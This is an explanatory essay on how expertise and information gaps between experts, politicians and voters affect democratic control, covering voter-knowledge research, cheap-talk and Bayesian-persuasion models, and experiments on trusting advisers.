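# Politicians and the persuasion of less-informed voters: how expertise gaps affect democratic control of decisions

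## Who decides, who knows, and what democratic control means

In a democracy, voters decide who governs, but they usually know less about public affairs than politicians do. Politicians, in turn, know less about reactors, vaccines or pension funds than the officials and experts who brief them. Political scientists, economists and philosophers study how far the better-informed can steer decisions that formally belong to the less-informed, and what lets the less-informed keep control of those decisions.

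An early statement of the problem comes in Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), where Socrates questions Gorgias, a teacher of public speaking. Gorgias says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed to. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to concede that the orator would win only before a crowd, meaning people who don't know medicine, since those who do would find the doctor more convincing. So a man without knowledge can persuade others without knowledge better than an expert can, and he needs only some device for appearing to know. Gorgias defends rhetoric by comparing it to boxing. If a boxing pupil hits his own father, he says, the city should blame the pupil and not the trainer.

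The speaker is equally skilled and the listeners equally ignorant in both of his stories, but the results are very different. Persuasion gets a patient in the sickroom to accept a treatment he needs, while in the assembly it gives the city a physician who can't treat anyone.

### The chain of delegation

Modern voters mostly choose people who will decide for them. Economists describe this as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. A stock example is a car owner and a mechanic. The mechanic understands the engine, the owner can't watch the whole repair, and the mechanic earns more from replacing a gearbox than from tightening a bolt. The gap in knowledge or the conflict of interest would do little harm alone, but together they let the mechanic sell the owner a gearbox the car doesn't need.

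Legislators also depend on people who know more than they do. In his lecture *The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), based on the book of that name he wrote with Mathew McCubbins, the political scientist Arthur Lupia describes how legislatures handle hundreds or thousands of bills. They delegate fact-finding, and control over what comes to a vote, to committees, and the committees delegate in turn to civil servants and experts. On most bills, most legislators rely on shortcuts, much as voters do.

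A *decider* is a person or body that makes a decision while knowing less than those who advise it. An *adviser* is the better-informed party whose statements reach the decider. One person can be both. For example, a finance minister is a decider when her officials tell her whether a tax reform will pay for itself, and an adviser when she tells voters that it will. Voters who later judge her on the results are also unknowingly judging officials they have never heard of.

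### Missing facts and missing training

Suppose a mayor has a private letter from the city's largest employer saying it will close its plant after the election. Any voter could understand the letter, and if a newspaper printed it, voters would know as much about the closure as the mayor does. This is an *information gap*, in which the adviser (here, the mayor) has facts that the deciders (the voters) lack but could use if told them truthfully.

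Suppose a government publishes everything behind its decision to license a reactor, including the safety analysis, simulation code and test data. A legislator could read all of it and still be unable to tell whether the engineers made a reasonable assumption about how a pipe fails. This is an *expertise gap*, in which the person deciding lacks the training or ability to judge the matter even with the same facts as the experts.

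Disclosure closes the information gap but may leave the expertise gap as wide as before. In *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, an essay on Lupia and McCubbins's book, Landa (2019) draws a similar distinction between having too little information and having more than one can make sense of. He argues that transparency is a good remedy for a shortage but may make an excess worse. A legislator who gets ten thousand pages about the reactor has more to search through but no better idea of which page matters.

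Someone who can't assess the advice she gets has to judge whether to trust the adviser. Landa points out that in the standard model of an expert talking to a layperson, the listener can't test what the expert says, so whether she believes it depends on what she thinks the expert stands to gain. He doesn't think this covers all political talk, because speakers also give arguments. A listener can test an argument against things she already accepts, much as someone who failed to solve a puzzle can recognise the solution when she sees it. How much this helps depends on the question, and it helps a voter weighing whether a tax is fair far more than it helps the legislator with the pipe.

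### Why voters don't close the gap themselves

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), under the name *rational ignorance*: a person may reasonably decline to learn something when the learning costs more than it would bring in. For a voter, the expected gain from studying an election is

gain = p × q × B

where p is the chance that her single vote decides the result, q is how much study raises her chance of picking the candidate who is better for her, and B is what that candidate's victory is worth to her. Take some illustrative numbers. Let p be one in ten million, let study raise her chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 80 percent, so that q is 0.2, and let the better candidate be worth $10,000 to her. The gain is then $0.0002, a fiftieth of a cent. If she spends ten hours reading and values her time at $20 an hour, the cost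 is $200, a million times the gain.

If the same person sat on a committee of eleven, and each of the other ten members was equally likely to vote either way, those ten would split evenly about a quarter of the time. Then p would be about 0.25 and the same study would be worth roughly $500, even though her intelligence and public spirit hadn't changed. This is one reason someone who neglects politics as a voter may prepare carefully for a jury or a school board.

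The calculation depends heavily on whose benefit goes into B. If the voter cares about her fellow citizens, and the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, the expected gain from her ten hours of study rises to $6,000, which makes it well worth doing. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), a study of how election forecasts affect turnout, notes that the same reasoning led Downs and later theorists to conclude that a strictly rational voter would not vote at all. Yet more than a hundred million Americans vote in presidential elections. Their reasons for voting, such as duty, enjoyment or loyalty to a side, may also lead them to learn something, and they pick up a good deal without extra effort from work, shopping and conversation. Downs's argument explains well why few voters study policy in detail, but it is a poor guide to how much they know.

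### What voters know

The largest collection of survey evidence on what citizens know about politics is by the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who gathered more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over about fifty years. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) reports that only four in ten of the questions were answered correctly by more than half of respondents, and one in four were answered correctly by fewer than a quarter. Most people could define a veto and knew that the constitution guarantees trial by jury. Most could not say what share of the public lives in poverty or how much of the federal budget goes to defence. Before the 1992 election, 86 percent of likely voters in one survey knew the name of President Bush's dog, while 15 percent knew that both candidates favoured the death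 penalty.

On a 50-question quiz, the average adult got about half the answers right. The best-informed 30 percent answered more than seven in ten correctly, while the least-informed 30 percent answered about one in four. Knowledge also varies with race, gender, class and age, and the people with the least power in other respects tend to know the least about politics.

More schooling has not raised political knowledge much. Delli Carpini reports a comparison of answers to 14 questions in a 1989 survey and in earlier ones. The share of correct answers was 4 to 15 percentage points higher in 1989 on eight of the questions. On the other six it barely changed or fell, in one case by 10 points. Among people with the same amount of education, knowledge seems to have declined on most of the questions.

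Many voters do notice, though, when politicians show them a clear difference between the parties. In 1956 and 1960, only about 20 percent of Americans saw the Democrats as the more liberal party on federal aid to minorities, and about as many named the Republicans. This was a fair reading, since the parties hardly differed on the issue. The parties then moved apart, and in 1964 and 1968 between 50 and 60 percent named the Democrats.

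*What Americans Know about Statehouse Democracy*, a more recent article that builds on Delli Carpini and Keeter's work, also finds that political knowledge is uneven. It varies by subject and between state and federal politics, enough to raise concern about democracy in the states. In a survey on the federal budget by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, large majorities in both parties were far from the correct figure for federal spending as a share of the economy. Many respondents also failed to say that the budget was in deficit, and the researchers wondered whether these people didn't know this or found it unwelcome.

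All of these are recall tests, given without warning to people who had no reason to prepare. They measure which facts voters lack, which is closer to an information gap than an expertise gap, and they don't establish that anyone voted differently because they lacked those facts.

### What voters would do if they knew more

The political scientist Larry Bartels tried to measure that in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He tested two reassuring ideas. One was that voters make up for missing knowledge with *cues*, simple signals such as an endorsement from a party or group. The other was that individual mistakes cancel out in a large electorate. The second idea goes back to the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet, who showed that if jurors judge independently and each is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large jury is very likely to be right. If each juror is right 55 percent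 of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always right.

Bartels used surveys taken after the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He grouped voters by social and demographic characteristics and estimated how the vote within each group varied with political knowledge. He then assigned each voter the choice this pattern predicted for a fully informed person in the same group. If, for example, 70 percent of well-informed retired union members in the Midwest voted Democratic and only 55 percent of poorly informed ones did, the method would predict that 70 percent of the whole group would vote Democratic if they all knew more. The method doesn't assume that knowledge favours one party, because information can push different groups in opposite directions.

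Voters did not choose as they would have if fully informed, and their errors did not fully cancel out. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for the same voter fully informed. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels looked back at the study and put individual choices about halfway between fully informed voting and a coin flip. The gap between the actual popular vote and the fully informed one averaged three points, enough to change the result of a close election. Bartels explained that Condorcet's result requires voters' errors to be independent, but millions of voters who see the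 same misleading advertisement make the same error.

The method's weakness is that it compares people who know a lot about politics with other people who know little, instead of following the same people as they learn. The two groups differ in more than knowledge. Someone who follows politics closely may be more partisan, more trusting or more attached to certain values than a neighbour of the same age, income and religion. If those traits explain why the two vote differently, teaching the neighbour the facts would not produce the predicted change.

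The way knowledge was measured adds to the doubt. Interviewers rated how informed each respondent was on a five-step scale from "very high" to "very low". Lupia notes that Bartels preferred these ratings to scores on factual questions, but an interviewer may well mistake fluency or confidence for knowledge. According to a reader's notes on the article (2008), the scale ran from .05 to .95, so a "fully informed" voter is slightly better informed than anyone in the data.

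Bartels's later evidence also casts doubt on using well-informed voters as the standard. In 1988 a majority of strong Democrats said that inflation had worsened under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. Bartels observes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are generally well informed. The ten points are therefore safest as a measure of how differently well-informed and less-informed voters behave. It is unknown how much of that difference a good political education would remove. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk used an easier standard, which took each voter's own views as given, and found that about 70 percent chose the candidate who best matched those views.

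### Competent choice and democratic control

Bartels was in effect measuring what Lupia calls competence. Lupia defines a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with different information, such as more of it. A *competent choice* is therefore one the decider would also have made with better information. She doesn't need to know much to make one. In Gorgias's story, the patient who accepts surgery chooses competently if he would also have accepted it had he understood his illness, even though he learns no medicine. A competent choice can still be bad for other people, because the definition takes the decider's own aims as they are.

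Citizens have *democratic control* when their considered wishes direct decisions and they can correct a decision they come to reject. A considered wish is one that people hold after thinking and hearing objections, though it may still rest on a false belief.

Competent choice and control can each exist without the other. In a hypothetical town, the council lets residents vote on which of two sites will hold a waste incinerator. They pick the eastern site, and would have done so even if they had known every relevant fact. But most of them wanted no incinerator, and the council has signed a thirty-year contract that it cannot end early. The residents chose competently between the sites but had no control over whether to build an incinerator at all.

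A second town debates for months whether to build a flood wall. Everyone relies on an old map that puts the houses outside the danger zone, so the town votes against the wall and the council obeys. Three years later a new survey shows the error, the town votes for the wall, and the council builds it. The residents directed the decision throughout, even though their first vote was not a competent choice.

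Real electorates can use the power of correction on very poor grounds. Bartels describes how voters punished President Wilson for shark attacks that he could hardly have prevented. The attacks killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and Wilson then lost as much as 10 percent of his expected vote in the towns where they took place.

In *If Democracies Need Informed Voters, How Can They Thrive While Expanding Enfranchisement?*, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild observes that most extensions of the vote in the United States made the country more democratic but lowered the average education of eligible voters. Judged only by how much voters know, these reforms were a loss, and arguments for giving knowledgeable people a larger say start from that judgment. But the new voters knew their own circumstances, and politicians had much less reason to ask about those circumstances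 before these people could vote.

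## When people can rely on a speaker who knows more

A voter who hasn't studied a question can listen to someone who has, but the speaker may want a different result than the voter would, and the voter may be unable to check the speaker's claims. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. A minister's forecast of what a reform will cost is close to cheap talk, at least until the actual cost is known.

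### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, only the speaker knows a number that matters to both sides. The listener hears the speaker's message and then chooses an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the speaker always wants a slightly higher one than the listener does. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives spending on a public project as a typical case.

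Suppose the director of a flood agency knows how much a new barrier should cost. The legislators who set the budget know only that the right amount is between zero and $300 million, with every amount equally likely. They want to spend exactly the right amount, while the director always wants $15 million more, a bias of 1/20 of the range. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget and the amount that side wants, so a $20 million gap is four times as bad as a $10 million gap.

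The director can't credibly give an exact figure. Suppose he learned that the right amount was $100 million. If legislators believed him, he would say $115 million and get exactly what he wanted. Legislators would expect this and subtract $15 million, so he would add $30 million, and so on.

He can be credible if he is vague, for example by saying "low" when the right figure is below $40 million, "middle" when it is between $40 million and $140 million, and "high" when it is above that. Legislators then do best to choose the midpoint of the range he names, which is $20 million for "low", $90 million for "middle" and $220 million for "high". A director who knows that the right figure is $100 million would like $115 million. If he says "middle", he gets $25 million less than he wants, but if he says "high", he gets $105 million too much, so he tells the truth.

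The scheme works only if the director is indifferent between two words at the point where their ranges meet. When the right figure is $40 million, he wants $55 million, which is halfway between $20 million and $90 million. When it is $140 million, he wants $155 million, halfway between $90 million and $220 million. As fractions of the whole range, these cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, reach the same values by computer.

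If b is the bias as a fraction of the whole range, this condition of indifference gives a simple rule:

width of each range = width of the range below it + 4b

In the example 4b is $60 million, and the ranges are $40 million, $100 million and $160 million wide. There is no room for a fourth. Even if the lowest range had no width at all, the other three would need $60 million, $120 million and $180 million, which is more than the $300 million available. Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, derives the general limit, which amounts to saying that N ranges are possible only if

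2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

The director can credibly distinguish between two ranges only if his bias, b, is below 1/4, which here means $75 million. If his bias is $75 million or more, he conveys no information, and the legislators choose $150 million whatever he says.

The ranges are wider for larger amounts because the director wants more money. When he says that little is needed, he is speaking against his bias, so legislators can trust him enough to place the amount needed within a fairly narrow range. They learn much less when he says that a lot is needed.

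Even a choice of three words helps the legislators considerably. With no message, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $87 million, and with three ranges it falls to about $38 million. The director gains too, but he would do better if he could commit to reporting exact figures honestly. He would then get just $15 million less than he wants every time, whereas with three ranges his typical miss is about $41 million. His bias keeps him from making such a promise credible, because he would want to add to each figure once he learned it.

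None of this guarantees that anyone communicates. If legislators ignore the director, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he is careless, they are right to ignore him. Sobel notes that talk can break down this way even when people have identical interests. However, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that speakers in the laboratory conveyed less as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but consistently more than the theory allows. Average earnings were close to those in the theory's most informative case. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such ranges exist, and supplied a correct one.

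Cheap talk tells listeners nothing when the speaker wants the same action whatever the facts are. A candidate who wants to win whether or not she is competent will always say she is competent. Comparisons can be more believable. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker who would exaggerate every figure can still credibly rank them. A director who wants more money for everything might be believed when he says the barrier is more urgent than the pumping station.

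### Two conditions for persuasion

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how far the speaker's interests differ from hers. Voters seldom know this, and they may also be unsure whether the speaker knows the subject. Lupia and McCubbins added both uncertainties to the model in their book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), and Lupia explains their version step by step in his lecture.

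A voter chooses between two options, such as passing a ballot measure or keeping the law as it is. A speaker tells her that the measure is "better" or "worse" for her, and he is free to lie. She starts with three beliefs, each a probability:

- b, that the measure really is better for her
- c, that the speaker shares her interests
- k, that the speaker knows which option is better for her

Suppose that b is 0.5, that she has as much to gain from a good measure as to lose from a bad one, that c is 0.8 and that k is 0.9. If the speaker knows the answer and shares her interests, he tells the truth. If he knows it and has opposed interests, he lies. If he doesn't know, his advice is no better than a coin toss. The chance that the advice is right is then

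k × c + (1 − k) × 0.5 = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

so she does well to follow it. If she thought the speaker equally likely to be a friend or an opponent, or was sure that he knew nothing, the result would be 0.5 and the advice would be worthless to her. Lupia proves that, without outside help, a speaker can persuade only if c is above 0.5 and k is above zero.

A voter ignores a speaker who is probably her opponent, because the two of them can't settle on strategies that make his advice informative. If he expected her to do the reverse of what he advised, he would tell the truth so that she chose wrongly. If she then began to follow his advice, he would go back to misleading her.

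Meeting the two conditions isn't always enough. Suppose the voter is 90 percent sure that the measure is bad for her, so that b is 0.1, and she is certain that the speaker knows the answer. If c is still 0.8, hearing "better" raises her estimate of the chance that it is good for her to only 31 percent, so she still votes no. She would change her vote only if c were above 0.9.

Both c and k describe what the voter believes about the speaker, and she can be wrong. Suppose a doctor urges voters to close their town's old hospital and build a new one. A voter thinks he understands hospitals and wants what she wants, so she votes yes. If she is right about him, she has made a competent choice without studying hospitals. But if a developer who wants the old site is secretly paying him, she trusts him for the same reasons and votes against her own interests. She can also wrongly distrust an honest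 doctor and learn nothing from him. In Plato's story of the assembly that elects an orator as physician, the citizens are wrong about k.

### What can take the place of trust

Lupia and McCubbins then add three outside forces that can make a speaker believable even when the voter doubts that he shares her interests.

The most direct condition for relying on a speaker is *verification*, a chance that a third party checks a statement and corrects it if it is false. In the model, the voter hears the truth with probability v, whatever the speaker wanted to tell her. If v is 0.8 and the speaker is an opponent who always lies, what she hears is still right 80 percent of the time, so a voter who began with no idea which option was better should follow it.

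If the penalty for lying is larger than anything a speaker could gain by misleading a listener, he tells the truth, and she can believe him even if she knows that he is an opponent. A smaller penalty stops only the lies that would gain him less than he would lose.

Costly effort is a less reliable substitute. A group that spends $1 million fighting a measure presumably expects to lose at least that much if the measure passes, so voters can infer that the stakes are high for the group. But opponents spend money too. Sobel uses education to explain the general difficulty. A degree signals a worker's ability to employers only because less able workers find it harder to get one. Similarly, a speaker's spending should raise a voter's trust only if people who share the voter's interests, or who know the facts, are more willing to spend than others.

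A speaker can prove some facts outright. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models in which speakers can withhold facts but can't lie are one of the two main branches of the theory, alongside cheap talk. Suppose candidates can publish their tax returns. The candidate with the cleanest return publishes it, voters assume that the others have something worse to hide, and the candidate with the next cleanest return then publishes too. Eventually, voters treat a candidate's silence as an admission that the return is bad. Sobel points out that this argument requires speakers and listeners to agree on which facts are good.

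Lupia and McCubbins tested their predictions with a guessing game. One person earned $1 for each coin toss they predicted correctly, after an adviser had said "heads" or "tails". Hidden rolls of a die decided whether the adviser had seen the coin and whether he earned money from the other player's success or failure. In some rounds the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a charge for speaking, or verification. According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, the results supported all of the hypotheses. But someone predicting a coin toss has no information except the advice, whereas voters usually have some idea of their own.

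### Advice on maths problems

Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, recruited 369 students at a large public university and gave them maths problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students had a minute to choose between two answers to each problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and earned nothing if they left it blank. Unlike an election, a maths problem has an undisputed right answer, and the students' earlier SAT scores showed how good each student was at solving such problems.

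Some students worked alone. In the other groups, Boudreau picked one student at random to be the "endorser". The endorser saw the correct answer and then ticked an answer to recommend, which the experimenter read aloud. Everyone knew that the endorser could lie and how the endorser earned money.

In the shared-interests condition, the endorser earned 50 cents for each listener who got the problem right. In the other conditions, the endorser earned 50 cents for each listener who got it wrong and lost 50 cents for each who got it right, but faced either a penalty for lying or a chance of verification. In the uncertain-verification condition, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether to check the answer. If a check exposed a lie, the endorser lost $2 and the listeners heard the correct answer, but the listeners never knew whether the answer had been checked.

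The $15 penalty was large enough to make honesty the better choice whatever the listeners did. With eleven listeners, an endorser who lied could gain at most $5.50 from their mistakes and would then pay $15, losing at least $9.50. An endorser who told the truth could lose at most $5.50. With a $5 penalty, however, a lie that fooled everyone left the endorser 50 cents ahead, while a truth that everyone believed cost $5.50.

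The table gives average earnings per problem, where 50 cents is a perfect result. The weaker students had SAT maths scores of 450 to 620, and the stronger students 740 to 800. The last column shows whether Boudreau found a statistically significant gap between the two groups.

| Condition | All students | Weaker students | Stronger students | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 | Yes |
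| Shared interests | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 | No |
| $15 penalty | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 | No |
| Certain verification | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 | No |
| $5 penalty | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 | No |
| $1 penalty | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 | Yes |
| 90% verification | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 | No |
| 70% verification | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 | No |
| 50% verification | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 | No |
| 30% verification | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 | Yes |

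When the endorser clearly had reason to be honest, students earned about three times as much as they did alone. It made little difference whether the reason was a shared interest, a heavy penalty for lying or the certainty of being checked. The weaker students also caught up with the stronger ones, although they were no better at maths than before.

The benefit shrank sharply when the endorser might profit from a lie. Students did no better on average than students without advice when the endorser faced a $5 penalty, a 70 percent chance of verification or a 30 percent chance. The other three uncertain conditions brought gains, but much smaller ones. Weaker students earned significantly more than they would have without advice in four of the six conditions, all but the $5 penalty and the 30 percent chance of verification. Stronger students did not earn significantly more in any of the six.

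The lack of a gap between weaker and stronger students therefore doesn't always mean that advice helped. With the $5 penalty, Boudreau found no significant gap, but the weaker students earned a cent less than weaker students who got no advice. At 70 percent verification, the gap closed partly because the stronger students earned ten cents less than stronger students who worked alone.

Students also did better when the chance of a check was 50 percent than when it was 70 percent, possibly because there were so few endorsers. A typical session had one endorser and eleven listeners, so the 31 listeners in the 50 percent condition probably heard only about three endorsers. One unusually honest or dishonest endorser could have changed the average a lot. The contrast between clear and unclear incentives is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of the weaker conditions.

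Boudreau argues that her results understate how much advice could help the public, because university students already know a fair amount of maths and so have less to gain. But the experimenter also told her students exactly what the endorser stood to gain, an advantage that voters lack.

### Advice in real politics

Lupia found a case in which voters could guess that for themselves. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures on car insurance. Premiums were high and rising quickly, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. Few voters could have compared the five texts in detail.

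In an exit poll, Lupia compared three groups: voters who knew a lot about the measures, voters who knew little about them, and voters who knew little but knew which side the insurance industry had taken. Voters in the third group used the industry's position as a cue and voted much like the well-informed ones.

Drivers could learn from the insurers even though many must have regarded them as opponents. The rule that an opponent's words are worthless applies to advice given only to the listener, and the insurers were campaigning in public, at great expense, to win over everyone else. According to Wikisum's notes on the book, a listener can learn from an opponent by watching him address people who share his interests. An insurer who backed a harmful measure just to confuse hostile drivers would also have misled his own allies.

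The poll has the same weaknesses as Bartels's study of uninformed voting. Voters who had learned the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as following the campaign more closely, and well-informed voters are an imperfect standard of comparison.

Interviewers in a telephone survey asked 1,464 people whether spending money to build more prisons was a good or a bad idea, and randomly varied what each person heard before answering. One fifth heard only the question. The rest first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents also said how much they thought the host knew about the consequences of building prisons, and how often they agreed with him on political issues.

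Lupia and McCubbins expected a host to have the most influence on people who thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with him, and less on people who thought he knew less or agreed with him less often. Lupia concludes from the results that a speaker's influence depends on these two perceptions. He argues that shared ideology matters because it leads people to see a speaker as knowledgeable and on their side.

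Random assignment makes it possible to measure how much hearing a host's opinion changed people's answers. It doesn't show why some people responded more than others, because their trust in Limbaugh or Donahue was not randomly assigned. Lupia lists the questions about the hosts after the question about prisons. If interviewers asked them in that order, some people may have felt closer to Limbaugh because he had just taken a position they liked.

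### Does choosing whom to trust take the same knowledge?

Landa observes that, in Lupia and McCubbins's account, the citizen no longer has to work out which policy is better, but she does have to work out who is knowledgeable and trustworthy. Speakers who don't share her aims also want her trust, so they have reason to pose as friends. A voter who can't tell a good policy from a bad one may be just as easy to fool about whom to trust.

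Lupia and McCubbins answer that judging a speaker takes different knowledge from judging the issue, and usually less of it. A Californian didn't need to understand insurance mathematics to guess that insurers dislike lower premiums. What she learned about the insurers in one campaign would also help her in the next. Boudreau's weaker students are good evidence for this, because they struggled with algebra but had no trouble seeing that an endorser would lose money by lying.

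That evidence covers only speakers whose incentives are clear. Boudreau reports that earlier researchers disagree about whom cues help in politics. Some found that cues narrow the gap between more and less sophisticated citizens, while Lau and Redlawsk found that cues work best for the most sophisticated citizens and tend to harm the least sophisticated. Boudreau's own stronger students had no such advantage when incentives were unclear, but they were strong only in maths, which is little help in guessing whether a stranger is lying. In politics, people who know the issues well often also know who is paying for a campaign. The objection is therefore strongest where a speaker's interests are hidden. Rules that reveal those interests, such as requiring campaigns to name their donors, should help the least-informed voters most.

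Judging whether a speaker knows the subject can be harder than judging what he wants. Credentials help in much the same way as Boudreau's $15 penalty. Sobel gives the example of the framed degree in a doctor's office, which patients can believe because a doctor who forged one would face heavy penalties. But he adds that the degree doesn't prove the doctor is a good one.

According to Landa, even well-placed trust can have a drawback. People tend to listen to the leaders they trust, so they hear arguments from only one side. A voter who generally leans towards a policy may keep supporting it even though no argument for it convinced her, because she never heard the opposing argument that would have convinced her.

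Penalties and verification reduce the need for personal trust, but they work only if someone can recognise a false statement. The experimenter in Boudreau's study could do this because they had the answer key. If engineers tell a legislator that a reactor's pipes are safe, only another engineer can check the claim, and the legislator then has to decide whether to trust that engineer.

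## Choosing the facts and the question

A penalty for lying has no effect on a speaker who tells only the truth. If he also decides what gets investigated, he can often persuade people who check everything he says and find no mistakes.

### An honest investigation designed to convict

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing there is a 30 percent chance the defendant is guilty. The judge minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full results.

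Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 of the guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in every 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

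The judge never holds a false belief, but the evidence doesn't make her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times in 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. The 30 innocent people she convicts would have gone free if nobody had investigated.

There is a limit to what the prosecutor can achieve, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief she started with. If she reaches 50 percent in some share of cases and zero in the rest, that share times 0.5 must equal 0.3. For a decider who starts out unconvinced, the general rule is

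highest approval rate = starting probability ÷ probability needed for approval

If the judge needed to be 90 percent sure, the prosecutor could get convictions in only a third of cases, and nine in ten of those convicted would be guilty. A more demanding judge gets better evidence because the prosecutor must provide it to win.

The same thing can happen with a policy pilot. Suppose voters think a job-training scheme has a 30 percent chance of working, and will support it if the odds are at least even. A minister who wants the scheme tests it in a town where employers are already hiring. If the scheme works, employment there is sure to rise. If it doesn't, employment still has a three-in-seven chance of rising. She publishes accurate figures either way, and wins approval 60 percent of the time.

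### A survey that makes every voter worse off

The politician can harm voters more when there are several of them, because she doesn't have to convince the same people every time. In an example from *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a proposal will benefit one of three voters by 1.1 and harm each of the other two by 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who benefits.

These numbers would fit a region's plan to build a hospital in one of three districts, A, B or C. Each district would pay £1 million in tax, and the hospital would be worth £2.1 million to the district that gets it. Before anyone knows the site, each district would lose £0.3 million on average, so all three would vote no. If everyone knew the site, the two districts without the hospital would vote no, and the plan would fail again.

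But a politician who wants the hospital can commission a geological survey that rules out just one site. If it rules out C, A and B each have an even chance of gaining £1.1 million or losing £1 million. That is an average gain of £0.05 million, so they outvote C. If the survey rules out A or B, the other two districts form the majority. The plan passes whichever site is ruled out, so each district loses £0.3 million on average. Although the survey is accurate, all three districts would have done better on average with no survey or a complete one.

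Voters can't easily defend themselves by insisting on complete information. Even if they agree in advance to reject any plan that comes without a full survey, two of the districts will want to approve the plan once a partial survey has favoured them. Alonso and Câmara add that the third district would struggle to prove in court that a survey had not been informative enough.

The districts in this example have conflicting interests, but the problem can arise even among voters who would all agree if they knew the facts. Suppose everyone would approve a scheme that works and reject one that fails. The scheme could fail in two ways, and some voters mind the worse failure much more than others. Evidence about which failure is more likely then divides them, and the politician can win with different majorities after different results.

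Alonso and Câmara prove that, unless a proposal needs unanimous approval, the number of voters who gain from the politician's test is smaller than the number of votes the proposal needs. In a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, at most two members gain. If three gained, the politician could make the test slightly less informative, keep their votes and win more often.

### Why a stricter voting rule can bring better evidence

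Under a unanimity rule every voter has a veto, so the evidence has to convince all of them. No voter can then be worse off, on average, than without the test. In the hospital example no survey could persuade all three districts, so the plan would fail and the districts would avoid the loss.

A stricter rule can also improve the evidence. Suppose five legislators think that a project has a 30 percent chance of working. All of them would approve a project that was sure to work and reject one that was sure to fail, but to vote yes under uncertainty, they need to be at least 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90 percent confident, respectively, that it will work. A politician who wants approval designs a test that convinces exactly as many of them as she needs. The formula from the prosecutor's case gives the following results for every 100 such projects.

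| Votes needed | Confidence the test must produce | Projects approved | Approved projects that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 4 of 5 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 5 of 5 | 90% | 33 | 3 |

The 30 projects that work pass under every rule, and the stricter rules stop only projects that don't work. Alonso and Câmara prove that no voter prefers any other rule to unanimity if voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order and agree on which outcomes would justify approval. If they agree only on the ranking, a majority that would have rejected the proposal without a test still does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under a simple majority. But unanimity may then block proposals that some voters want.

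Unanimity is usually criticised because one holdout can stop a good project. That doesn't happen in the table because even the most sceptical legislator can be persuaded. A sixth legislator who opposed the project on principle would make any test pointless under unanimity. Legislatures also can't choose a new voting rule for every bill. The result is more useful for recurring decisions where everyone knows which way the investigator leans. Alonso and Câmara suggest criminal trials, where prosecutors usually want convictions more than jurors do.

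### What these results take for granted

The prosecutor can't hide or alter a result once he has it, which separates his case from cheap talk. A minister who can quietly drop a pilot after a bad month has made no such commitment, so a sensible voter should trust her published pilots less.

Voters must also know how the politician designed the test and revise their beliefs correctly. If they didn't ask whether a rise in employment would have happened anyway, the minister could win with an even weaker pilot. Careful reasoning therefore limits this kind of persuasion but doesn't prevent it.

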